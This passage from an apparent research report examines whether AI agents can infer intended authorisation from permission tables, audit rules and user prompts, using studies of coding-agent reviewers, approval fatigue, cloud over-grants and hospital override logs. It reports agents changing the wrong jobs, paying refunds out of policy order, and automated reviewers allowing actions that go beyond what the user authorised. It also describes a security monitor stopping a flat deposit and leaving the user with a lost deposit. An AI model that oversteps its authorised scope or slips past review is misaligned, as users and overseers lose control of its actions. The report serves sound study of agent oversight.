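The reviewer that saw the intent best avoided unauthorised changes on the original requests, partly because it let few runs change anything. Once the term was clear, every set-up acted more often, and between 40% and 49% of the runs that changed something changed a wrong object. All these errors came from requests about a range of tickets, such as "my stale jobs for ticket range 48xx". The planner had misidentified the jobs the user meant, and the small model couldn't check them because it had no view of the system. Telling the small model to decline when unsure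 made almost no difference, with 30 unauthorised changes instead of 29.

Contracts had other advantages. When Wang and colleagues added an extra request to the planner's copy of the user's message, contracts completed the real task in 27 of 30 runs, compared with 16 for the reviewer shown the intent. Neither setup carried out the extra request. The reviewer could only accept or refuse a whole command, while the small model could carry out part of a step. Every object that changed under contracts was also named in that step's contract, which would help an auditor trace a mistake, though even a precise contract can name the wrong jobs.

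### Who decides what the task covers

A declared scope would solve part of the problem with Ben's agent. Suppose Dee tells it to clear the overdue invoices and limits it to viewing and entering invoices. When it finds the new account number on the supplier's invoice, it cannot update the bank details, even though Ben's account has permission to. It has to report the bounced payments instead. The scope wouldn't necessarily stop it from asking Fay, the auditor, to approve a payment, because Fay would be using her own permission.

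But Dee has already done the difficult part by deciding that "clear" doesn't include correcting a supplier's details. If the agent drafts the scope for her approval, it may well include those corrections, since the payments keep bouncing. The check at the start of the session would pass because Ben's permissions cover the change, and Dee might approve the draft without noticing the addition.

Somebody has to interpret the task, and people who see permissions as evidence can reply that the organisation's rules help with this. The other clerks, Ana and Cai, lack Ben's permission to change bank details, which suggests that the office doesn't regard such changes as part of a clerk's work on overdue invoices. The same reasoning suggests that "clear" doesn't mean "approve the payments" when said to a clerk.

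Ownership records might also help with Wang and colleagues' ticket ranges. An access matrix can record who owns each job, which would show which jobs "my" refers to in "my stale jobs", though probably not which of them are stale. Their small model had no such record.

But the rules don't show whether Dee wanted the agent to enter missing invoices or find out why others are stuck, since they allow a clerk to do both.

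## The case for asking people instead of inferring

On the third view, the agent should ask Dee what she meant by "clear", because no record, whether a permission table, a log or a declared scope, can establish what she wants. Records can support a guess, but the system should state how uncertain the guess is and ask when a wrong guess would matter.

### The argument that nobody can verify intent

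Bhatia and Neuman (2026) make the argument in detail in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*. Just before an agent's action takes effect, a system can check whether the action follows the rules, such as whether a payment is under a limit. It can also try to check whether the user wanted the action. People call both checks verification, but Bhatia and Neuman think a system can verify only that an action follows the rules.

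Their reason is that verification needs a fact to compare the prediction with. Anyone can look up the amount of a payment afterwards, but not what the user wanted, which was in the user's head and has no formal definition. Feedback is a poor substitute because a user who accepts the result may have wanted something else and settled for it, and because people also judge a decision by how it turned out.

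Bhatia and Neuman object to the name, but not the engineering, of Verifiable Intent, a standard Mastercard and Google released in 2026. The standard uses cryptography to tie a purchase to the amount, merchant and time window a person approved. In the payments office, a similar signature could prove that Dee allowed the agent to spend up to $5,000 on overdue invoices this week, but not that she wanted the money sent to the supplier's new account number.

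The word "intent" causes further confusion. *SoK* (2025), a review of agent security that Bhatia and Neuman criticise, defines an "intent trust score" as a tool's trustworthiness multiplied by the safety of its likely output. "Intent" here means the agent's planned step, so an action the user never wanted could still score highly.

Authorisation is different, because the facts and the organisation's rules can settle it. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents in business settings, treats authorisation as a function A(a, r, W, P) of the action, the request, the state of the world and the rules, with a value of 1 or 0. The same request can be authorised in one situation and forbidden in another, so the agent may have to find the record that shows which applies.

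### Whether estimates are still useful

Bhatia and Neuman still want systems to estimate intent, but as an openly uncertain score reported separately from a pass or fail for the rules. However, they also describe a "calibration paradox", in which tuning the score requires comparing it with outcomes that nobody can observe. Taken strictly, this would undermine their own proposal, since a confidence of 90% means little if nobody can check it.

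The paradox is less serious if "what Dee wants" means what she would say if asked, which is how this report defines intended policy. A system could then ask people about a random sample of its decisions. If it gave 200 actions a score of 0.9 and people endorsed about 180 of them, the score would be calibrated to their answers. Those answers would contain errors, but so do pain scores, which doctors get mainly by asking patients and which are still useful. People's answers are also partly predictable. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues correctly predicted 85.1% of people's decisions about sharing data.

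Even a rough estimate can help a system decide when to ask. Suppose that an action is wanted with probability p, that a mistake would cost L, and that asking costs c in time and interruption. If the person always answers correctly, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p)L > c, or p < 1 − c/L.

Suppose asking costs $1, and p is the agent's estimate of the probability that the person wants the action. If undoing a mistake would cost $5, the agent should ask only when p is below 0.80. If a mistake would permanently lose $10,000, it should ask unless p is above 0.9999, and no realistic estimate of intent is that reliable. This supports Bhatia and Neuman's recommendation to set the threshold mainly by how reversible the action is. Money sent to a forged account is hard to recover, so the agent should ask before changing the bank details, no matter how confident it is that the change is genuine.

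A designer can also limit the harm from a bad estimate by letting the estimate narrow the agent's permissions but not widen them, as with declared intents in Muruaga's system. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that applies this rule to estimates of intent and can make the agent ask when an estimate is too uncertain.

Refusing an action also involves a guess about what the user wants. In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, an agent pays a deposit to reserve a flat, and the letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor stops the process, and the user loses the deposit. Some users would have handed over the documents to keep the flat, and others would have negotiated. Bhatia and Neuman think the system should have let the user choose which loss to accept.

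### Why a known task may not determine the permissions

Suppose Dee answers, and the agent knows exactly which operations the task needs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) shows that there may still be several correct sets of permissions, although least privilege seems to imply only one, the smallest that will do the job.

Xu uses "grant" for the whole set of permissions an agent receives for a task. Let T be the set of operations the task needs, and let A(F) be the set of operations a grant F allows. F is sufficient if T ⊆ A(F). It is a minimal sufficient grant if no other sufficient grant allows a proper subset of A(F).

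To take an invented example, suppose the office's software has only two permissions that include viewing invoices.

| Permission | View invoices | Enter invoices | View salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice clerk | yes | yes | no |
| Finance reader | yes | no | yes |

An agent that only needs to view invoices could use either one. Both are minimal, since the software offers nothing narrower and neither contains the other. The task doesn't determine which to choose, so the office has to decide whether it is more worried about false invoices or leaked salaries.

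To estimate how common this is, Xu built tasks by grouping related operations from the tables in which Microsoft and Google list what each permission allows. In Microsoft Graph, which programs use to access Microsoft 365 data, between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks had no unique minimum, depending on the type of authorisation. For Google's services, the share was 3.2% of 2,822 tasks. The share in everyday use could be quite different, because the tasks came from these tables and not from records of agents at work.

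One of the Google tasks is to read information about a project in BigQuery, a data analysis service. One minimal grant allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something. The other allows 565 operations, 61 of which change something, so it is larger by total operations but smaller by changes. Xu compared such pairs on four measures of risk, and for 28.7% of the Google pairs, which grant was smaller depended on the measure.

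Ratings of how powerful a permission is don't necessarily help. Microsoft gives the same privilege level to two minimal grants for managing app permissions in Microsoft Graph, though one reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses at which programs request operations) and the other reaches 11. Xu also asked six leading models to choose from lists that mixed minimal grants with larger ones. The models picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option on the list was at least as good as the model's choice on all four measures and better on at least one.

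Vendors could remove many of these ties by adding narrower permissions, such as one that only allows viewing invoices. Until they do, somebody has to choose, and Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. The ties also make it harder to infer a task from its permissions. An agent with the finance reader permission might conclude that the office wants it to look at salaries, when the office granted the permission only so that it could view invoices.

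### What asking costs

Agents that check with the person they act for overstep less often, but people are not good at answering a long series of questions. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four asked the user to approve actions at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that its permission settings covered, and users could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. When the agents didn't ask, they tended to rely on a language model to review actions, and users had little control over it.

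The questions agents ask users are often hard to answer. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

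Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts, a widely quoted figure for approval fatigue. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, so they do object when they have something they can judge.

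In a more direct test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so people with something to lose may do better. Still, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved some type of action without looking closely.

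If people catch only a share d of unwanted actions, asking is worthwhile when d(1 − p)L > c. With d at 0.136, a question that costs $1 is never worth asking about a $5 mistake, because it would save at most $0.68. Asking about the $10,000 payment may still be worthwhile, but people would miss most bad payments. d also falls as the number of prompts rises, so trivial questions make people less likely to catch serious mistakes.

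Anthropic's response is auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic reported these error rates in March:

| Test | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Allowed the action | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Allowed the attempt | 5.7% |

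In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. As a sceptic would expect, the model usually went wrong in inferring what the user wanted.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands in the August experiment, but the danger was clear from the commands themselves. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines actions that were wrong because of a limit on the task, such as deleting a colleague's files while tidying up. The automatic reviewers in three coding agents approved between 54% and 93% of these actions. Of the 143 actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in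 anything the agent's tools had returned.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether it helps to tell the reviewer who owns each object. Across ten model set-ups, the miss rate was 58% without ownership details and 59% when the reviewer received both those details and the tools' outputs. Ownership records alone therefore may not show which objects a phrase like "my stale jobs" covers. Adding a sentence that stated whose objects the agent could change, and in which part of the system, cut the miss rates of the products' own reviewers from 67–92% to 8–26%. The researchers took these sentences from their answer key, so a real user's wording would probably help less. But the result suggests a way to ask people less often, since one stated rule covers many actions that would otherwise each need approval.

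People may be reluctant to commit to such rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 35 people without a software background choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent later asked about actions that went beyond its task, they approved 67%, compared with 40% for a group whose agent needed approval for every action.

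Some of those approvals may have been sincere. Someone who agrees to $12 of travel insurance may have discovered that they want it, even though the task didn't include it. An approval can reflect a new wish, a settled preference or just fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. A program that approved everything would match 97% of the answers that Claude Code's users give, without any information about what they want.

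### Where the three positions disagree

A careful supporter of any of the three views would have the agent ask before changing the supplier's bank details. They would disagree about how often it needs to ask in less obvious cases, which depends largely on matters of fact:

- How accurate are existing permissions? If over-grants are rare, a permission is better evidence that the organisation wants someone to have that access.
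- What do permissions omit? Audit rules may supply some of what is missing, such as which steps different people must carry out. The rest has to come from a person.
- How do organisations settle conflicts between rules? An agent can follow a known order of priority, but without one it would have to guess which rule people care about more.
- Can policy mining, which derives general rules from existing permissions or logs, recover the intended policy? It might only reproduce old mistakes in a tidier form.
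- Do limits designed for people suit agents? An office may tolerate a broad permission because a clerk can do only so much with it in a day.
- Do agents make better decisions when they have the organisation's rules? An agent could have accurate rules and still ignore them, or treat every permission as an instruction.

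## How many granted permissions were ever meant or needed

The more permissions an organisation has granted without meaning to, the less an agent can learn from any one permission. Published measurements don't count these unintended permissions directly. Some researchers compare permissions with what a program needs, software companies compare them with what people use, and auditors compare them with the organisation's own rules. All find a large excess, but somebody may have meant to grant a permission even if it is unneeded or unused.

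### Permissions that programs don't need

*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) studies 789 applications written for AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service. Each application consists of one or more small programs, called functions, and a policy in which the developer lists what those functions may do. The paper introduces a tool, PrivLess, that reads the code and works out which permissions it needs.

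PrivLess finds each call that a function makes to a cloud service, then looks up the permission for that call in a database compiled from Amazon's documentation. The excess is the set of permissions that the developer granted but the function doesn't need. Before computing it, the tool corrects the list of needed permissions in two ways. It removes any that the developer didn't grant, on the assumption that the developer's policy works, so the study cannot detect functions with too few permissions. It also adds some granted permissions that the code doesn't visibly use, if the function uses the same service in a similar way. This allows for actions such as writing logs, which can happen without an explicit call.

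By this measure, 47.7% of the applications had permissions they didn't need. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. Across the whole sample, developers had granted 538,390 permissions and the code needed 1,896, so 99.65% of the granted permissions were unnecessary.

That last figure depends heavily on how the researchers counted wildcards. A single line that grants every action in S3, Amazon's file storage service, can count as 229 permissions. The 184 applications with wildcards account for about 98% of all the permissions in the study. The other 605 applications had about 15 permissions each on average, and the researchers estimate that 62% of those were unnecessary.

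One of the case studies has another counting problem. A photo-management application has 18 functions that share a policy of 29 permissions, which makes 522 grants. PrivLess kept 22 of the 29 permissions for every function. Yeboah-Duako and Datta report this as a fall from 522 to 22, or 95.8%, but the first number counts each permission once per function and the second counts it once for the whole application. Counting each permission once in both cases gives a fall from 29 to 22, or 24%. If they compiled the overall totals in the same way as the 95.8% figure, those totals also overstate the excess.

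Even the seven permissions that PrivLess removed may not be surplus. They are for face recognition, and the tool found no code that used them. But the application is meant partly to identify faces, and it has functions for creating and deleting collections. Its login code also uses a technique that hides calls from PrivLess, so the tool may have missed other calls elsewhere. The researchers couldn't test this application because it failed to deploy. When they ran the other four case studies with reduced permissions, they attributed only one failure to a permission that PrivLess had wrongly removed.

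The paper also reports that 18.8% of applications have unnecessary permissions to raise their own privileges, for example by taking on a more powerful role, but its own counts give a lower figure. Permissions to raise privileges appeared in 93 of the 789 applications (11.8%), and 19 of those applications needed them. The other 74 (9.4%) did not, though some of the 19 may also have had more than they needed. Another 12 applications had permissions that could help an attacker avoid detection, such as permission to delete security alarms, and none of them needed these.

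The sample is public code collected from GitHub in October 2025. One case study is a starter template and another is a clone of Twitter. Companies may be more careful with their live systems, or less, and permissions for software may not resemble permissions for staff.

### Permissions that people don't use

The best-known figures on permission use come from Microsoft. Its *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) drew on more than 500 risk assessments and found that accounts used 1% of the permissions granted to them. Its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024), which covered 209 million human and software accounts, put the figure for 2023 at 2%. The accounts belonged to customers of Microsoft Entra Permissions Management, a tool that Microsoft sold for finding and removing excess permissions. Microsoft has since dropped the product, giving its retirement date as 1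 November 2025 in *Important change announcement* (Dadzie, 2025).

A low percentage was almost inevitable in this data because more than half of the accounts had access to every permission and every resource. Microsoft counted about 51,000 permissions, which seems to be the number of different kinds. An administrator who had all of them and used 100 kinds in three months would have used 0.2%.

A more recent study, Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in business applications. Oso, which sells authorisation software, found that workers used 4% of their permissions over 90 days. Many of the unused permissions belonged to people who never opened the software. In most applications, only four workers in 100 did anything, and those who did used 17% of their permissions. The 17% figure is more relevant to an agent that takes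 over a regular user's account. Oso warns that the sample represents only part of the market, because all the employers had invested in tools for managing access or data risk.

In *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), Oso's partner in the study, the data security company Cyera, concludes that organisations can revoke unused access "without anyone noticing". This is doubtful for permissions that people need only occasionally. Suppose Eli, the second manager in the payments office, approves payments only when Dee is away. If Dee takes no leave for three months, Eli's permission will look unused. If the office then revoked it, nobody would notice until Dee fell ill and payments stopped.

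Ninety days is a short time for judging whether a permission is needed. A permission that someone needs on one day a year has about a 75% chance of looking unused in a randomly chosen 90-day period, and one needed on one day every five years has about a 95% chance.

### Unused and unintended access

The unused 96% includes at least three kinds of access. One is access that nobody intended, and a recent audit of US Customs and Border Protection found a clear case. According to FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities*, all of the agency's more than 76,000 network users could use a highly privileged account, which would have let them change other people's passwords or alter security settings. The agency blamed its failings partly on human error and revoked the excess privileges the auditors had identified.

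Organisations want some of the access that goes unused. An office may let every manager approve payments so that work continues when one is away. Oso attributes much of the excess to organisations granting broad access to avoid blocking work. A manager who chose a broad role for that reason may well approve the surplus permissions if asked. In that case they are not over-grants, even if they violate least privilege.

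The third kind is emergency access, such as the permission some hospitals give staff to open any patient's record in a crisis. The organisation hopes nobody will need it, so one would expect it to go unused for long periods if the arrangement is working.

The fact that someone used a permission doesn't prove that anyone meant them to have it, either. Suppose Fay, the auditor, approved a payment last month because a colleague asked her to and the system still let her.

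| | Used in the past 90 days | Not used in the past 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Dee approves payments | Eli can approve payments when Dee is away |
| Not intended | Fay approves a payment after becoming the auditor | Ben can still change bank details after his one-off job |

Logs can show whether a permission was used, but not whether anyone meant to grant it. An agent that treated use as approval would wrongly accept Fay's permission, which was used but not meant, and wrongly reject Eli's, which was meant but not used.

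A developer may deliberately grant a permission to a program that doesn't need it. In a restaurant-ordering application that Yeboah-Duako and Datta examined, one line accounted for 517 of the 570 grants. It let every function control the release of new versions of the software, although none of them ever did so. The researchers think the developer wanted to support automated releases, which a separate system carries out. If they are right, the developer had a real purpose but gave the permission to the wrong programs.

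### How over-grants arise

How an excess permission arose affects what an agent can learn from it. When people change jobs, their old permissions often stay in place. *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP’s IT Access Control* (Jamison, 2026) reports that 17% of Customs and Border Protection employees who changed positions within the agency kept access they no longer needed. Regular reviews should catch such cases, but the Transportation Security Administration, which screens US air passengers, did not carry out annual reviews. *TSA’s weak IT access controls increased likelihood of ‘catastrophic damage,’ watchdog finds* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that auditors blamed staff shortages, limited resources and time, and inadequate policies. An agent should therefore check whether the holder of a permission has changed jobs since receiving it.

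Permissions also outlast short projects. Oso mentions permissions that someone granted to unblock a project, fix a fault or run a report, and that nobody withdrew. Ben has this kind of permission.

Templates and default roles may include permissions that no one ever decided on individually. Yeboah-Duako and Datta's starter template has five functions, each performing one database operation. Its policy gives all five the same six permissions, so 25 of the 30 grants are surplus, and anyone who builds on the template without editing the policy inherits them. Of the 789 applications, 699 used only one policy for all their functions.

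Office software has the same problem. In Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records, administrators can assign a "profile" that bundles many permissions. Oso and Cyera found that organisations manage more than 80% of access this way, although Salesforce recommends small profiles with separate additions for each role. In many organisations about 5% of users were administrators, but in some nearly 30% were. Cyera reports that permissions to view or change all data often remained in place after the reason for granting them had passed.

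The supplier can also change a bundle after the customer has adopted it. In December 2021, AWS accidentally added permission to read the contents of stored files to a policy that its support service uses. AWS had intended the service to see only descriptive information about customers' resources. Because the permission was added by mistake, an agent could not have reliably inferred the customers' wishes from it.

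Developers also grant permissions before they know what they will need. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found policies that allowed access to services for features the developer had never built or had since removed. Such a permission is evidence of a plan, and the agent would have to find out whether anyone still intends to carry it out.

### How much weight a grant can bear

None of these studies gives the share of unintended access that the system grants, which an agent needs to calculate the likelihood ratio. Trying a low value and a high one shows how much this share matters. As in the earlier example, suppose that the agent starts with a 10% estimate that some access is intended, and that the system grants 95% of intended access. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 divided by the assumed share.

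| Unintended access that has a grant | Likelihood ratio for a grant | Estimate after finding a grant | Estimate after finding no grant | Grants that are over-grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 68% | 0.6% | 32% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 17% | 1.1% | 83% |

At the low rate, a grant makes an unlikely hypothesis probable, but at the high rate it barely changes the agent's estimate. A missing grant is strong evidence at either rate.

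The last column shows why "over-grant rate" is ambiguous. Even when the system grants only 5% of unintended access, 32% of all grants are over-grants, because there is nine times as much unintended access as intended access. Two vendors could therefore report over-grant rates of 5% and 32% for the same organisation.

An average rate also hides large differences between grants. Every network user at Customs and Border Protection had access to the privileged account, whether or not anyone intended it, so the ratio for that permission was 1 and having it was no evidence that a user was meant to. An individual action granted through a wildcard is nearly as weak as evidence. A developer who grants every S3 action so that a function can save images also gives it permission to delete them. If the developer had listed the delete permission separately, it would be better evidence that the function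 is supposed to delete things, unless the list came from a template. An agent should use a different rate for each kind of grant, if anyone has measured them.

### What a better study would measure

The most direct method would be to draw a random sample of grants and ask the people responsible for each one whether they would approve it now. Auditors already use random samples to check whether former staff still have access. At US Citizenship and Immigration Services, they tested a statistical sample of staff who had left in the 2021 financial year and found that 98 of 297 still had access, HSToday reports. The auditors didn't need to ask about anyone's intentions, because the rules required the agency to disable leavers' access immediately, but for current staff somebody has to judge each grant.

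In 18% of organisations, Amazon's AI services can take on roles with seriously excessive permissions, according to Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026). The problem therefore extends to AI, but an agent can't use a share of organisations to work out how likely it is that any one of its own permissions is a mistake. Estimating that requires a sample of individual grants. A random sample of 400 would estimate the share of over-grants to within about five percentage points. The researchers should record whether each grant came from a role, a wildcard or an individual request, since a simple random sample might consist almost entirely of permissions from a few broad roles.

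Administrators may approve whatever access already exists, particularly if revoking it could cause trouble. To limit this bias, the researchers could include permissions that the system doesn't grant, without saying which ones those are, much as Bauer and colleagues asked people in charge of doors about a list of possible users. This would also give an estimate of how often the system fails to grant access that administrators want users to have. The form should let administrators answer that they want the user to have the access for regular work, to cover for a colleague or only for emergencies, that they don't want the user to have it, or that they have never thought about it. Comparing the answers with the date of last use would show how often unused permissions are unwanted.

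## What permissions leave out and what audit rules add

Suppose the payments office ran such a survey and corrected its permissions. Ben could no longer change bank details, Fay could no longer approve payments, and the managers would endorse every remaining permission. An agent told to clear the overdue invoices would still lack most of what it needs to know, because a table of people, actions and resources cannot record it.

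| Missing from the table | What the office might want |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Dee approves payments only for goods that have arrived |
| Amount | Payments above $5,000 need both managers |
| Order of steps | A clerk checks each invoice against the order before anyone approves it |
| Priority between goals | When cash is short, small suppliers get their money first |
| Duty to act | Somebody pays every valid invoice within 30 days |
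| Cases that fit no rule | If two firms claim the same debt, the clerk stops and tells Dee |

More elaborate access rules can express some of what simple permissions leave out. An attribute-based rule can compare a payment with a limit, and a dynamic separation-of-duty rule can check who carried out the previous step. Access rules are less suited to priorities and duties because they take effect only when somebody makes a request, so a rule can block a payment to a large supplier but can't start one to a small supplier.

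### A refund that has to come last

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) tested a case in which the order of steps matters. A business customer has suffered a service outage and wants a refund. The company's policy is to check what the customer is entitled to, open a ticket and offer a 30-day extension. If the customer declines, the agent offers a 50% service credit. The agent may pay a refund, of up to $500, only if the customer declines the credit too. The agent has permission for all these actions, and a sensible agent that didn't know the policy might well pay the refund straight away.

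The researchers ran six models five times each in several set-ups. In one, the agent saw all its tools in a single list. In another, a coordinator passed the work to specialist agents. The third was Skilder, the researchers' own commercial product, in which an agent has to load a role before it can use that role's tools. Some runs also had a guard, software that blocks the refund until the earlier steps are recorded.

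| Set-up | Guard | Runs with a premature refund (of 30) | Runs completed correctly (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single list | no | 9 | 20 |
| Specialist agents | no | 18 | 9 |
| Skilder | no | 5 | 25 |
| Single list | yes | 0 | 27 |
| Skilder | yes | 0 | 24 |

These failures occurred even though all the agents had instructions to look up the written policy, which gave the correct order. An agent with only its permissions could not have found out that the refund came last. The guard worked equally well with either set of tools because somebody had written the order into it. However, in four of the 12 Skilder runs where it blocked a refund, the agent never went on to make a valid one.

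Another of their tests shows how little a refund limit conveys about what the agent should do. A customer demanded $1,200, the agent's limit was $500, and the right response was to pass the request to someone more senior. With the limit enforced, no refund above $500 went through in 60 runs. But in nine of them the agent wrongly paid $500, which was within the limit but which the customer had not agreed to accept instead. These were simulations with invented customers, so the rates may differ at a real support desk.

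### When staff need access they don't have

Hospitals have the opposite problem, since their permissions don't cover all legitimate work. Most safety-critical systems refuse access when it's unclear whether someone should have it. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, notes that hospitals grant it, because a doctor who can't see a record may harm the patient.

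They usually manage this with an override known as "break the glass". *Federated Privileged Identity Management for Break-the-Glass* (Preuveneers and Joosen, 2014) describes how the system warns users that they lack permission, asks for a password and a reason, then lets them in and logs the access. In one of the paper's Belgian examples, a family doctor works a shift at an out-of-hours centre and later wants to discuss a patient with the patient's regular doctor. The rules don't cover this foreseeable need. Access to the centre's records ends with the shift, so the doctor who worked it has to break the glass to read their own report.

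Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed the access logs of a Norwegian hospital with an override mechanism. They concluded that staff used it too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* reports that staff in Norway had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, and that about 45% of users had done this. A record counts towards that half even if only one person opened it this way, so the figure doesn't measure the share of accesses. A project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, comes closer to measuring that share. According to Hystad, it found that overrides accounted for about 15% of all the documents that staff opened. At eight other hospitals that shared a record system, staff used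 the override 54,096 times in one month, or roughly 1,800 times a day.

This makes a missing grant weaker evidence that an action is unwanted, but how much weaker depends on what else the agent knows. In the earlier example, 5% of wanted actions lacked a grant. If every override at Rikshospitalet was legitimate, and staff opened everything they needed, about 15% of wanted actions there would have lacked one. The table below keeps the earlier assumption that the system grants 20% of unwanted actions.

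| Probability that the access is wanted, before checking permissions | After finding no grant, if 5% of wanted access lacks one | After finding no grant, if 15% lacks one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 90% | 36% | 63% |

The top row might describe an employee who has no known connection with the patient. A missing grant is a good reason to think the access is unwanted, even in a hospital with many gaps. The bottom row is more like a nurse with the patient in front of her. At the higher rate of gaps, her access is still more likely than not to be wanted, even though the grant is missing. An agent whose task plainly requires a record it can't open should therefore report the gap rather than conclude that the organisation doesn't want the task done.

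The 15% could be too high or too low. Hystad cites a survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers in which 17.6% admitted having read a patient's record without a professional reason at least once, so some overrides are probably snooping. But 26.5% said missing access had prevented them from carrying out tasks, and when people give up on a task, the log shows no override.

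In principle, auditors could use the reasons that staff type in to tell legitimate overrides from the rest. Røstad and Edsberg found that many of the reasons in the logs they studied were ready-made or uninformative, and they thought the log was too large to audit for misuse. At Rikshospitalet, a third of the heaviest users didn't consciously choose among the reasons on the list. Where staff had given an informative reason, Røstad and Edsberg could use it as a starting point for a rule that would make the override unnecessary. Røstad argued in her doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), that access should follow the process of care.

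Norway's standard for patient records already had a version of this idea. In its main example, a surgeon decides that a patient should have a check-up in a year, and this decision opens the record to whichever doctor carries out the check-up. The access is therefore tied to a specific purpose. However, when Sørlandet, a hospital trust in southern Norway, introduced the scheme in 2012, the software couldn't match every treatment process and staff found the overrides cumbersome, so the trust granted wider access than it had originally wanted. Some overly broad permissions are thus a response to complaints that earlier ones were too narrow.

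### What audit rules show about an organisation's fears

Norwegian hospitals have two kinds of override, one for ordinary work that the rules did not anticipate and one for emergencies. A permission table would show both as "may open the record". But Hystad explains that the health sector's security code requires hospitals to follow up every use of the emergency override as a deviation. An agent that read this rule could infer that the hospital would rather nobody needed the emergency override, which it could not infer from the permission alone.

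Separation-of-duty rules are more specific. They slow an organisation down, because a second person has to be available, so it presumably thinks reducing the risk is worth the delay. If the payments office bars anyone who enters an invoice from approving its payment, an agent can infer that the office worries about invented invoices. If the office also keeps auditing apart from approval, the agent has a reason not to ask Fay, whatever her permissions allow. Some business systems also have rules that require the same person to carry out two steps. *Enforcement of entailment constraints in distributed service-based business processes* deals with these "binding" constraints alongside mutual exclusion. They suggest that the organisation worries about handing a case to someone who doesn't know it.

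A review threshold shows roughly how large a possible loss must be before an office thinks a check is worthwhile. Suppose that a second manager's check costs $20 in working time and the office requires one for every payment above $5,000. If the office set the threshold where the check just pays for itself, it expects about one payment in 250 of that size to be wrong, since 0.004 × $5,000 = $20. This assumes that the check catches every error and that a wrong payment loses the full sum. In practice, the threshold may just be a round number that an accountant suggested. Even so, the threshold helps an agent decide when a mistake would be expensive enough to justify a question. It also shows why the agent shouldn't split a $9,000 payment in two, since avoiding the check that way would defeat the rule's purpose even though it follows the wording.

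Logging rules are weaker evidence, particularly where the law imposes them. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) notes that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals to record who opened a patient's record, when, and what they did. A hospital's log therefore reflects legislators' concerns, which the hospital may not share.

Audit rules also supply some of the duties that a permission table lacks. In XACML, a standard language for access policies, a rule can carry an "obligation", something the system must do when it approves a request, such as notifying an administrator. These duties arise only after somebody has decided to take an action, so they would not require anyone to pay an overdue invoice.

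An organisation may also state a concern in its rules and do little about it. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, found that health trusts did not systematically follow up their staff's access to patient records. At two of the four trusts it examined, employees had borrowed each other's usernames and passwords, so the log did not always show who had read a record. The number of overrides is part of the difficulty. In a simulation, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* found that a large hospital could not feasibly check them all, and that checking even a few percent would be a big job.

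### Looking for a recorded reason

Auditors could review more of a log if software first set aside every access with an obvious reason. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) developed a way to do this using the rest of the hospital's database, where the reason is usually recorded. If Dr Dave opened Alice's record and the appointments table lists Alice with Dr Dave, the appointment explains the access. They considered using permissions as the explanation but rejected the idea, because hospitals let far more people open a record than have a reason to. Tight rules are hard to maintain when medical students, for example, can change departments every week.

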